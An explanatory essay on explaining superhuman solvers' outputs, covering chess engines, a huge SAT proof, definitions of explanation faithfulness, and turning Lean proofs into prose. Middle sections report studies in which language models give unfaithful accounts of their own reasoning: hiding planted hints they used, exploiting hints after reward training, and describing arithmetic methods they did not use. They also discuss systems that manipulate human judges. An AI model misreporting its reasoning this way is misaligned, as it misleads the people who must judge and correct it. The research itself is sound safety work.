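# Explaining the outputs of superhuman solvers to people, and how capable the explainer must be

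## What does a superhuman solver hand back?

Some computer programs find answers that no person could have found. They prove theorems, design proteins, and play chess and Go better than any grandmaster, but they often return answers in a form that people cannot follow. A person or another program then has to explain the output in a way that people can use. Computer scientists and mathematicians study how to do this and how capable the explainer must be. Recently, so have researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm.

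A *solver* is a program that finds answers in one domain, and a superhuman solver does so better than the best people. An *explainer* is a person, an ordinary program or an AI model that turns the solver's output into something a person can follow. An *engine* is a solver that plays a board game. Engines became superhuman early. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have improved steadily since.

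What there is to explain depends on what the solver returns. A theorem-proving solver can return a *formal proof*, written in a language so strict that a small program can check every step. A solver that designs things, such as molecules or code, usually returns the design with no argument for it, and people test it to find out whether it is good. A game engine returns a move, an evaluation (a number for how well a player stands) and a *principal variation*, the sequence of best moves for both sides that the engine predicts from the position.

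### A move, a number and a line

Chess players and chess programs share one scale of strength, the Elo rating, on which only differences matter. Count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

For a lead of 100 points this gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$, or 64 points from a hundred games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match with this result, in which the program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, in 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero therefore played about 100 Elo points better than Stockfish under those conditions. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99, and a player that far behind has little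 reason other than trust to accept the stronger player's moves.

AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and learned the rest by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of what the program had learned, describes its two components, a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The search explores many continuations of the current position, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet visited often. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's value instead of playing the game out, and averages that value into the record of every move that led there. After many rounds, the engine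 plays the move with the most visits, or picks among moves in proportion to their visits. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the move probabilities control how broad the search is and the value controls how deep it must go. The results of search and of finished games serve as training data for the network.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, so at the match's one minute per move it looked at nearly five million positions before each move. An explainer receives very little of this, because AlphaZero returned only one move, one number and one line of play. The line shows what should happen if both sides play well, but not why the other moves fail, which is often what a learner wants to know ("why can't I just take the pawn?").

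The number also explains little, though this varies by engine. The version of Stockfish in that match scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed and named, such as material, king safety and piece mobility. A person could at least read the terms of the sum, even if the engine had applied it to positions many moves away from the one on the board. AlphaZero's value has no named terms, so any reasons behind it lie in the network's *internal state*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

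No one has a proof that an engine's move is best, either. The evidence for the move is the engine's record against other players, which is weaker than a formal proof.

### A proof that nobody can read

A formal proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that an answer is right without giving anyone any idea why. The standard example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is impossible. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825.

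The two halves of this theorem need different kinds of evidence. For 7,824, the solver returned a colouring, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, it had to rule out every one of more than $10^{2300}$ colourings, a count given in Lamb's (2016) news report, *Maths proof smashes size record*.

Heule and Kullmann later showed how such a proof works on a smaller problem, in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017). The problem is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red and blue so that no sum $a + b = c$ of three different numbers is all one colour. There are 512 colourings. If 1 and 3 are both blue, then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue (2 + 4 = 6), and then 7 and 9 must be red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9). But now 2 + 7 = 9 is all red. This chain of deductions rules out a quarter of the colourings, and five more chains rule out the rest.

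The Pythagorean proof uses the same sort of reasoning on a very large scale. The solver split the problem into a million cases, split each of those again, and ran on 800 processor cores for about two days. Written out, the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time, then check it in another 16,000.

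People can trust the proof without reading it if they trust the program that checks its steps and the 19-line program that translated the original question into logic. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp rebuilt the proof in a more detailed format, which took up 389 terabytes, and ran it through a checker they had formally proved correct. The checker confirmed all million cases. People still have to trust that the logical formula expresses the question they meant to ask.

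So people know that the theorem is true. They also know a little about why. Heule and colleagues looked at the colourings that work up to 7,824 and found that, once one fixes the colour of a single number (otherwise every solution has a mirror image with the colours swapped), 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every solution. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Now

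$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

so 7,825 can have neither colour. This looks like an explanation, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check it. But it only pushes the question back a step, to why those four numbers have no freedom, and for that the only known answer is the enormous case split. The blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016) lists all seven triples that contain 7,825 and finds nothing in them to mark the number out as a barrier. Kullmann himself told Lamb that the solution gives no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible.

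Heule and Kullmann's *The Science of Brute Force* argues that for hard questions of safety and security, knowledge is more important than understanding, provided that one can trust the answer. This seems right for computer chips, which are verified with the same solving methods, because an engineer who learns that no input makes the chip fail has what he needs. It is less convincing for mathematics, because the two-colour proof does not help with the next problem. For three colours, the paper could report only that a working colouring exists up to ten million, and whether there is a limit at all remains open.

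Their better reply is that people can study huge proofs. Checking a proof also shows which of the original constraints it used. For chip designs these are often few, so an engineer learns which parts of the design were irrelevant to the property being checked. They concede that proofs for colouring problems usually use many of the constraints, which limits the insight.

People sometimes come to understand a solver's result through a separate proof. In 2014 a computer produced a 13-gigabyte proof of a special case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns how evenly two values can be spread along an infinite sequence. The next year the mathematician Terence Tao proved the general statement with theory, but his proof was new and did not explain the computer's.

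### Keeping the solver ignorant of people

Some safety researchers see an advantage in a solver that has as little information about people as possible, rather than one built to explain itself. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network and produces arguments and metrics in its favour. If the system models what people approve of, its design may be good or may only look good to the people judging it, and they are poorly placed to tell which. If the system models only transport, a good-looking design is better evidence of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to exams, where a student's mark reveals less about what he knows if he practised on past papers instead of learning the material. They add that manipulating people is much easier with a good model of their psychology, so a fault in a system that has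 one can do more damage.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a similar design called STEM AI. Its developers would confine a model to problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use inspection tools to make sure it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people, but notes that it could still create other models that reason about things outside its domain. He also notes that the approach would yield powerful technology without helping anyone understand how to make AI systems safe.

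STEM AI has no explainer. Another proposal on Hubinger's list comes closer to pairing a solver with an explainer. Developers train one model to act in an environment and a second model to tell a human whatever the human needs to know to predict the first model's actions. They then discard the first model and use only the second.

The other half of the idea appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. It describes an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts. The agent would read mathematics and computer science, know little else about the world, and never learn to communicate with people about other subjects. A separate model translates ordinary mathematical language into formal statements, the reverse of what an explainer does. To get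 results back to people, Dalrymple and colleagues rely mainly on checking. The top level on their scale of guarantees requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand, but they consider the level below it enough for formal proofs, because people then need to understand only the checker, which is a few hundred lines of code.

The full pair, a solver that knows nothing about people and a separate model that communicates with them, is therefore a combination of these proposals rather than a design worked out in any one of them. An explainer has to know something about people, at least what its reader already understands, so the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe move from the solver to the explainer. That helps if the explainer can be a much weaker system, but if it has to be nearly as strong as the solver, its builders end up with the powerful system with knowledge of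 people that they set out to avoid.

Many solvers in 2026 do not fit this scheme because they are language models, which learn from human writing and write up their answers in prose. Such a solver does not obviously need a separate explainer, but its account of how it reached an answer may be readable and still wrong, and checking that takes separate tests.

In the Pythagorean case, a small checking program with no mathematical ability is enough to establish that the theorem is true. But Kullmann, one of the three people who obtained the proof, could offer no underlying reason why it is true. An explainer has to do more than the checker does, and it may or may not have to do what the solver does. This leaves open how much of the solver's ability it needs.

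## What makes an explanation faithful?

How capable an explainer must be depends on what people require of the explanation. Researchers usually require it to be "faithful", but they disagree on what that means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how researchers had tested explanations of language-processing programs and found no consistent definition. They argue for separating faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind an answer) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). They give the example of a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and wrongly assumes that it describes how the program reached the forecast.

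For a solver's output it helps to separate four standards:

- *Same answer*: someone who follows the explanation arrives at the solver's answer.
- *True claims*: every statement in the explanation is true.
- *The solver's own reasons*: the reasons in the explanation are the ones that produced the answer.
- *Graspable*: a person who has heard the explanation can handle new cases.

### Seventeen times twenty-three

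Suppose a solver multiplies 17 by 23 digit by digit, as schools teach it: 17 × 3 = 51, 17 × 20 = 340, and the sum is 391. A person asks why the answer is 391, and the explainer says that it is 20 squared minus 3 squared. This works because

$$17 \times 23 = (20-3)(20+3) = 20^2 - 3^2 = 400 - 9 = 391.$$

To test whether an explanation leads to the solver's answer, one can hide that answer, give someone the explanation and see what they get. If the explanation is itself a procedure, one can also run it on many inputs and count how often it agrees with the solver, a measure called fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test assumes two programs give the same answers only if they reason in the same way, an assumption they describe but do not endorse. Multiplication is a counterexample, because two methods can agree on every pair of whole numbers and work by different steps. A mismatch therefore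 shows that an explanation is wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that it gives the solver's reasons.

We can test whether an explanation's claims are true by checking each one separately. A person can do this by hand for the explanation of 17 × 23, and an engine can check many of the claims in chess commentary. The explanation of 17 × 23 passes this test, but so would "23 is a prime number", which is true and doesn't help explain the answer.

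Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by giving them new problems, as has been done with chess players and ideas taken from AlphaZero. Someone who has learned the difference-of-squares trick, for example, can work out 18 × 22 in their head as 400 − 4. For 17 × 24 they would need 20.5² − 3.5², so the trick is useful only for some pairs of numbers.

Explaining 17 × 23 = 391 as 20² − 3² is correct arithmetic, but it is unfaithful to a solver that multiplies digit by digit using a stored table. Detecting this requires examining how the solver works. Someone who only wants the product has no reason to care, but the difference matters for predicting the solver's errors. Suppose the table wrongly lists 6 × 4 as 26. The solver still returns 391 for 17 × 23, which doesn't use that entry, but it returns 386 for 16 × 24. A reader who believes the explanation would correctly calculate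 20² − 4² = 384 but fail to predict the solver's answer. A reader who knows about the digits and the table could at least guess where errors would come from.

### When the solver's own reasons matter

Any valid argument is enough to explain why a theorem is true, whether or not the solver used it. Tao's proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem does this, even though a computer had proved a special case by a different method. The computer's method matters only to people who want to reuse it or to know which problems the computer is likely to solve next.

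When nobody can verify a move or a design, an explanation can be true without helping people judge it. Suppose an engine recommends a pawn move that no grandmaster would have chosen, and the explainer says that it gains space on the kingside. That may be true, but plenty of losing moves gain space, so people would still be relying on the engine's track record. To help them judge whether the engine has gone wrong in this position, the explanation has to contain the engine's own reasons. If the engine chose the move because its network overrates a certain kind of position, a true remark about space hides the fault.

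A program might propose a drug molecule because one laboratory's faulty equipment gave similar molecules high scores. A good chemist could still write a sensible account of why the molecule ought to work, even though that account would not be the program's reason for proposing it. Chemists will eventually find out whether the molecule works by making and testing it. The solver's own reasons are therefore most valuable where a test would be slow, expensive or dangerous, or would cover only part of what people care about.

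One objection is that the real reasons may be useless to a person. AlphaZero chooses a move using values averaged over millions of positions, and a complete account of that would teach a player nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they suggest grading faithfulness by degree, for a particular task or kind of input, instead of declaring a method faithful or not. For a move that people can't verify, it might be reasonable to require the explanation to include the reasons that would change the engine's choice if they turned out to be mistaken.

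People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the program well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against testing faithfulness by measuring whether users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the program's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. A proper test has to involve the solver, either by changing what the explanation names as important and running the solver again, or by examining its internal state.

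### Asking the solver

The obvious way to get the solver's own reasons is to have the solver explain itself. AlphaZero cannot do this because it does not produce language, but a language-model solver can.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case similar to the multiplication example. Researchers traced the internal state of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The explanation gives a correct method that a child could learn from, but it does not describe what the model did. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to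 do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanations to match its methods.

Sometimes a model's explanation does match its computation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its internal state. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. The missing trace is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the addition case, because the researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

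Tracing takes hours per prompt, so most studies test explanations from the outside. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used a test called *counterfactual simulatability*: can a person who has read a model's explanation predict its answers to related questions? For instance, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The procedure has four steps. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another prompt generates related questions. People then work out from the explanation what the model should answer to each of these, and drop the questions for which nothing follows. Finally, the model answers them. The score is

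$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right],$$

where $C^*$ is the set of related questions that remain, $h(x')$ is the answer that the person expects and $o(x')$ is the one that the model gives. It is simply the share of correct predictions.

GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 scored between 77% and 84% on yes/no questions that need several facts, where guessing would give about 50%. In one case GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations that a model wrote before answering were about as precise as those it wrote afterwards, which is surprising if the model reaches its answer by writing out the steps. Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were, and the ratings had almost no correlation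 with precision (0.012). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more accurate about the model.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people could have predicted the answers with no explanation. Chen and colleagues did not measure that, but they did check that the test could detect bad explanations. When they made the model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

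### Planting a reason

Another approach is to give the model a reason and see whether it mentions it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long series of steps, the chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers first asked a multiple-choice question as it stood, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so they checked whether the chain of thought gave it any credit. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the measure out formally, and in words it is

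$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hint that the model credits to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hint}}.$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results along with a larger follow-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In one part of the study, reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, and they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for explanations of solvers because developers often train solvers by rewarding right answers, which does nothing to encourage an accurate account of how the solver reached them.

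Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and credited the hint in 70% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Model size made little difference to this rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly double its earlier figure, which Young says is probably due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of crediting the hint.

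Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the definition used. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic scorers judged the same 10,276 cases and rated 74%, 83% and 70% of them faithful. They disagreed most about hints that quoted a professor's opinion, where one scorer rated 97% of cases faithful and another 54%. The stricter scorer required the chain of thought to rely on the hint, not just mention it. A chain of thought can mention that a professor favours option B, include a promise to check, give an irrelevant calculation and conclude B. Whether that counts as admitting the reason for the answer is a matter of judgment, so 25% and 39% should not be taken as fixed properties of those models.

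Which text people read also matters. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* found the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but models may only be learning to write final answers that justify a result and leave out how they reached it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses much of the evidence about the solver's reasons.

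*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint may work through the written steps. In one of its examples, a hinted model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads it to the hinted option. These steps may well have helped produce the answer. But the reader sees a strange interpretation without knowing that a hint led to it, and someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know that.

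### Predicting the model, with a baseline

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore went back to prediction and added the missing baseline. They gave 18 models questions drawn from real data, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

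$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it closes a third of the gap to 100%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues cite its results as positive too.

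In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all the predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models know something about themselves that outsiders do not by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap, depending on the model family, and the outsiders' explanations closed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the outsider was the stronger model, but the outsiders' provided about nine tenths of the benefit. This is encouraging for separate explainers, with the large reservation that the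 outsiders here could answer the questions themselves, whereas a superhuman solver's explainer could not.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to mistakes that models make in ordinary use, rather than to planted hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B got the range of a short random-number function wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They could therefore establish, without looking inside the model, that the names had misled it. They also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effect of such edits. Its predictions were no better with three tools that read the internal state of the model under study than with the conversation alone. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never that one led to the other.

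Training produced better results. Models that practised predicting how edits would change their own answers became better at it, including on new kinds of prompt. Training them to explain their behaviour in prose gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a method gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions, so success with hints may not carry over to explaining a solver's answer to a hard problem.

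They point out that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and does not need its prediction. This should work for many solvers. If the explainer says that a chess move works because the bishop's diagonal is open, one can put a pawn on the diagonal and run the engine again, which takes no skill at chess. The extra pawn also changes other things in the position, so a single edit proves little, and Karvonen and colleagues discarded edits that changed several things at once. Edits also cannot distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. The digit-by-digit solver with a correct table would return the right product for every pair of numbers anyone tried, so the explanation by squares would pass every test of this kind.

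## Can fixed rules turn a formal proof into readable text?

A formal proof should be the easiest of a solver's outputs to explain, because the solver has already written down every step of the argument. A program can put each step into words without any mathematical ability, using only a list of the kinds of step and a sentence for each. Programmers have been trying this since at least 1976, the date of an attempt cited in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025).

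### One sentence per step

Many theorem-proving solvers write their proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs with its own checking program. A Lean proof is mostly a list of commands called tactics. At every point in the proof there is a list of hypotheses one may assume and a goal one still has to prove. Each tactic changes the hypotheses or the goal, until nothing remains to prove.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines a number $x$ as even if $x = r + r$ for some $r$. The proof below follows an example from Hattori and colleagues, with small changes.

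```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) : Even a ∧ Even b → Even (a + b) := by
  intro ⟨⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩⟩
  have key : a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) := by
    rw [hr, hs]
    rw [Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_assoc]
    rw [Nat.add_left_comm s r s]
  exact ⟨r + s, key⟩
```

The `intro` line assumes that $a$ and $b$ are even and names their halves $r$ and $s$. The `have` line states an intermediate claim, which the three `rw` ("rewrite") lines prove by turning its two sides into the same expression. The `exact` line finishes the proof by giving Lean $r + s$ as half of $a + b$.

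Hattori and colleagues wrote templates by hand for each tactic. For a rewrite that uses hypotheses, the template is "By using [assumptions], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]." Lean records the hypotheses and the goal before and after every tactic, so a program can fill the gaps by copying. For the whole proof this gives something like:

> Assume that a = r + r and b = s + s. We will show that a + b is even. First we show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). By using a = r + r and b = s + s, this becomes (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s). By using the associativity of addition, this becomes r + (r + (s + s)) = r + (s + (r + s)). By using s + (r + s) = r + (s + s), this becomes r + (r + (s + s)) = r + (r + (s + s)), which is true. So r + s is half of a + b, and a + b is even.

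Every sentence is true and matches a step of the formal proof. The text leaves out how the solver found the proof, which may have taken thousands of failed attempts, but a reader who only wants to know why the theorem holds doesn't need that. The text is still bad because three of its seven sentences just rearrange brackets.

### Merging steps and unfolding them

Older programs had a worse version of this problem because they started from smaller steps. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) reproduces the text that a 1987 program generated for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. That text repeatedly cites "modus ponens", the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". Ganesalingam and Gowers point out that no mathematician would bother to mention it.

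In the 1990s several groups worked on producing better text, including Coscoy, Kahn and Théry (1995) in *Extracting text from proofs*. A system called PROVERB merged the small steps of a proof before putting them into words. *PROVERB*, its designers' outline of the system, defines "assertion level" steps, each of which applies a whole definition or theorem. Suppose a proof contains the facts that $x$ is in $A$ and that $A$ is a subset of $B$. A purely logical proof first unfolds the definition of "subset" into "for every $u$, if $u$ is in $A$ then $u$ is in $B$", then substitutes $x$ for $u$, then applies modus ponens. At the assertion level, these three steps become the single step "$x$ is in $B$ because $A$ is a subset of $B$".

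PROVERB then produces text in three stages, which Huang and Fiedler describe in *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG*. It first puts the proof into a linear order and plans what to tell the reader, then chooses wording and combines similar statements, and finally makes the sentences grammatical. They report that it works particularly well on textbook-sized examples, which are smaller than the proofs people want explained.

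*Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) takes its rules from conventions found in a collection of human-written texts. *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs* (Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy, 2004) describes a program meant to keep only the mathematically interesting parts of a proof.

Kyle Miller and Patrick Massot have built a program of this kind for Lean (Miller and Massot, 2023, *Informalizing formalized mathematics using the Lean theorem prover*). In Lean, "$f$ is a function from $X$ to $Y$" and "$f$ is injective" are separate hypotheses. The program identifies which object each hypothesis is about, collects the facts about that object, and prints one sentence: "Let $f : X \to Y$ be an injective function." It also introduces consecutive objects of the same kind together.

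Some Lean commands do not translate well, because people write Lean for a computer to check. An author may pass a theorem arguments that happen to work but would mean nothing to a reader. For commands such as `exact`, the program therefore takes the complete low-level proof that Lean built from the command, breaks it into simple steps and describes those instead of what the author typed.

This produces more text than anyone wants to read at once, so the output is an interactive web page on which readers can open and close the details. Miller and Massot give the example of a page that reads "We see that $(n+1)^2$ is positive", with a button marked "Why?". Pressing it shows that this follows because $n + 1$ is positive, and pressing again shows the names of the library theorems behind both facts. Unlike a textbook, which has to settle on one level of detail, a page made from a formal proof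 can show every step, because Lean required a person or a solver to fill in every gap.

For the even numbers, the page could open with three short sentences: $a = r + r$ and $b = s + s$; so $a + b = (r+s)+(r+s)$; so $a + b$ is even. The three rewrites that rearrange the brackets would be hidden behind a "Why?" after the second sentence. A program can hide them without judging that they are trivial, because they belong to the `have` line in the proof's structure. But the same rule hides anything deep in the structure, including the main idea if the solver put it there. Miller and Massot suggest that machine learning could one day set the starting level of detail, so they do not think structure alone is enough.

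Their guiding principle is that the output must never be wrong. It may be ambiguous or incomplete, though they count that as a bug. In a later talk, *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, Miller (2025) says the reason for using fixed rules is that programmers can trace a bad sentence to the rule that caused it and fix that rule. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) also argues that rules can make machine-checked mathematics readable without losing precision.

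Fixed rules are laborious to extend because someone has to write new ones for describing each new mathematical concept. Miller reports that these rules in his program mostly cover topology, while Mathlib contains 103,000 definitions.

### What a teacher would say

A teacher would probably use objects to explain why the sum of two even numbers is even. A number of socks is even if you can sort them into pairs with none left over. If you put two such piles together, every sock still has its partner.

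This is less rigorous than the rule-made text, but it makes clear that the important step is regrouping the two numbers into one set of pairs and that the rest is routine. Lean's record of the proof doesn't mark that difference, because the checker needs every step equally.

The teacher's version also shows where $r + s$ comes from, since the combined pile of socks contains $r + s$ pairs. In the rule-made text, $r + s$ appears in the third sentence for no apparent reason, and the reader finds out only at the end that it works.

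Finally, one can see what would fail without the assumptions. If the second pile has an odd sock, so does the combined pile. A program without mathematical ability can recover part of this by deleting the assumption that $b$ is even and running the proof again, which Lean will reject. This shows only that this particular proof uses the assumption. Finding out whether the theorem needs it means looking for a counterexample. Here a program would find one quickly by trying small numbers ($2 + 1 = 3$), but for most research-level theorems a counterexample would be harder to find. Miller would like his pages to answer questions such as where a proof uses a given hypothesis.

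One could test whether people understand each version by asking them about the sum of two multiples of three. Someone who heard the sock explanation can replace pairs with triples. A reader of the rule-generated text could also work it out, but would first have to notice that most of the text didn't matter.

### A solver whose steps suit the reader

Ganesalingam and Gowers instead built a solver whose proofs would be easy to put into words. They did not allow it to do anything a good mathematician wouldn't do, such as searching widely or going back to try something else. The program solves simple problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance), and earlier programs could also solve all of them.

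One of the program's problems is to show that if $A$ and $B$ are open sets, then so is $A \cap B$, the set of points in both. A set is open if, for each of its points, all points within some distance also belong to the set. The program takes a point $x$ in $A \cap B$. Since $A$ and $B$ are open, there is a distance $\eta$ that works for $A$ and a distance $\theta$ that works for $B$. The proof requires a distance $\delta$ that works for both. The program leaves $\delta$ unknown and continues until the argument requires $\delta \le \eta$ and $\delta \le \theta$, then sets $\delta$ to the smaller of $\eta$ and $\theta$.

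Templates turn the program's moves into text, usually one sentence per move, in the order the program made them. A second set of rules then removes repetition between neighbouring sentences. For example, if one sentence ends by establishing $x \in A$ and the next begins "Since $A$ is open and $x \in A$, there exists $\eta > 0$…", the rules change the opening to "Therefore, since $A$ is open". The same proof always produces the same text.

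These write-ups give the solver's own reasons, which language models' accounts of themselves often fail to do. The text even explains why $\delta$ is the smaller of the two distances, the kind of information missing from the rule-made text about even numbers. The templates work because the program makes moves that a reader would also make, not because the templates are especially clever.

To test the write-ups, Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five of the problems the program had solved, without telling them why. They posted the 15 proofs on Gowers's blog in random order and asked readers to comment and to score them for clarity and style. Nobody suspected that a program had written any of them, but readers criticised its proofs and preferred the human ones for most problems. One complaint was that the program spelled out how it had found the right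 values for variables such as $\delta$. Readers of a mathematician's blog probably know how to prove that $A \cap B$ is open, but a student seeing the proof for the first time might have liked that explanation best.

In a second post they revealed that one proof in each set of three came from the program, and let readers vote on which. Each problem drew at least 300 votes, and the first drew over 1,000. About half of the voters picked the program's proof, compared with the third expected from guessing. Slightly under half of those who picked correctly said they were sure. Many had noticed that one proof in each set ended with "we are done", which the designers had deliberately left in. The votes measured how human the writing looked, but nobody tested whether the program's proofs taught readers as much as the students' did.

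This approach is hard to extend to superhuman solvers. Ganesalingam and Gowers discuss the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades when a program solved it in 1996 after eight days of computing. They describe that proof as more like a series of arbitrary steps, with no signs of progress along the way. Templates could turn each step into a correct English sentence, but the reader would learn only that each step is allowed. Long searches add a difficulty that their easy problems did not raise. If a program finds a short argument after a long search, a write-up faithful to the program has to include the search. For harder problems they planned two documents, a proof and a separate account of how the program discovered it.

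### Letting a language model write the text

Language models write much better English than templates do, and they can summarise. Hattori and colleagues combined language models with templates. A language model first wrote a plain-English description of each definition and theorem in Mathlib. It then used the relevant descriptions to fill the gaps in the templates for each step, and finally summarised the steps, starting with the innermost. In the even-number proof, it would first condense the three rewrites into a short argument for the `have` line and then fit that argument into the whole proof.

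Hattori and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. One of the three researchers, who has a degree in applied mathematics, judged 1,242 of the steps by hand. Of these, 89% were correct when the model had both the templates and the library descriptions, and 53% when it had neither. Without templates, the model tended to leave out necessary information or add things that didn't belong. But templates also increased the share of steps that contained false information, from 2.5% to 5.2% when the descriptions were available. Hattori and colleagues explain that the model was vaguer without templates. It wrote less about the specific variables and hypotheses, so it had less to get wrong.

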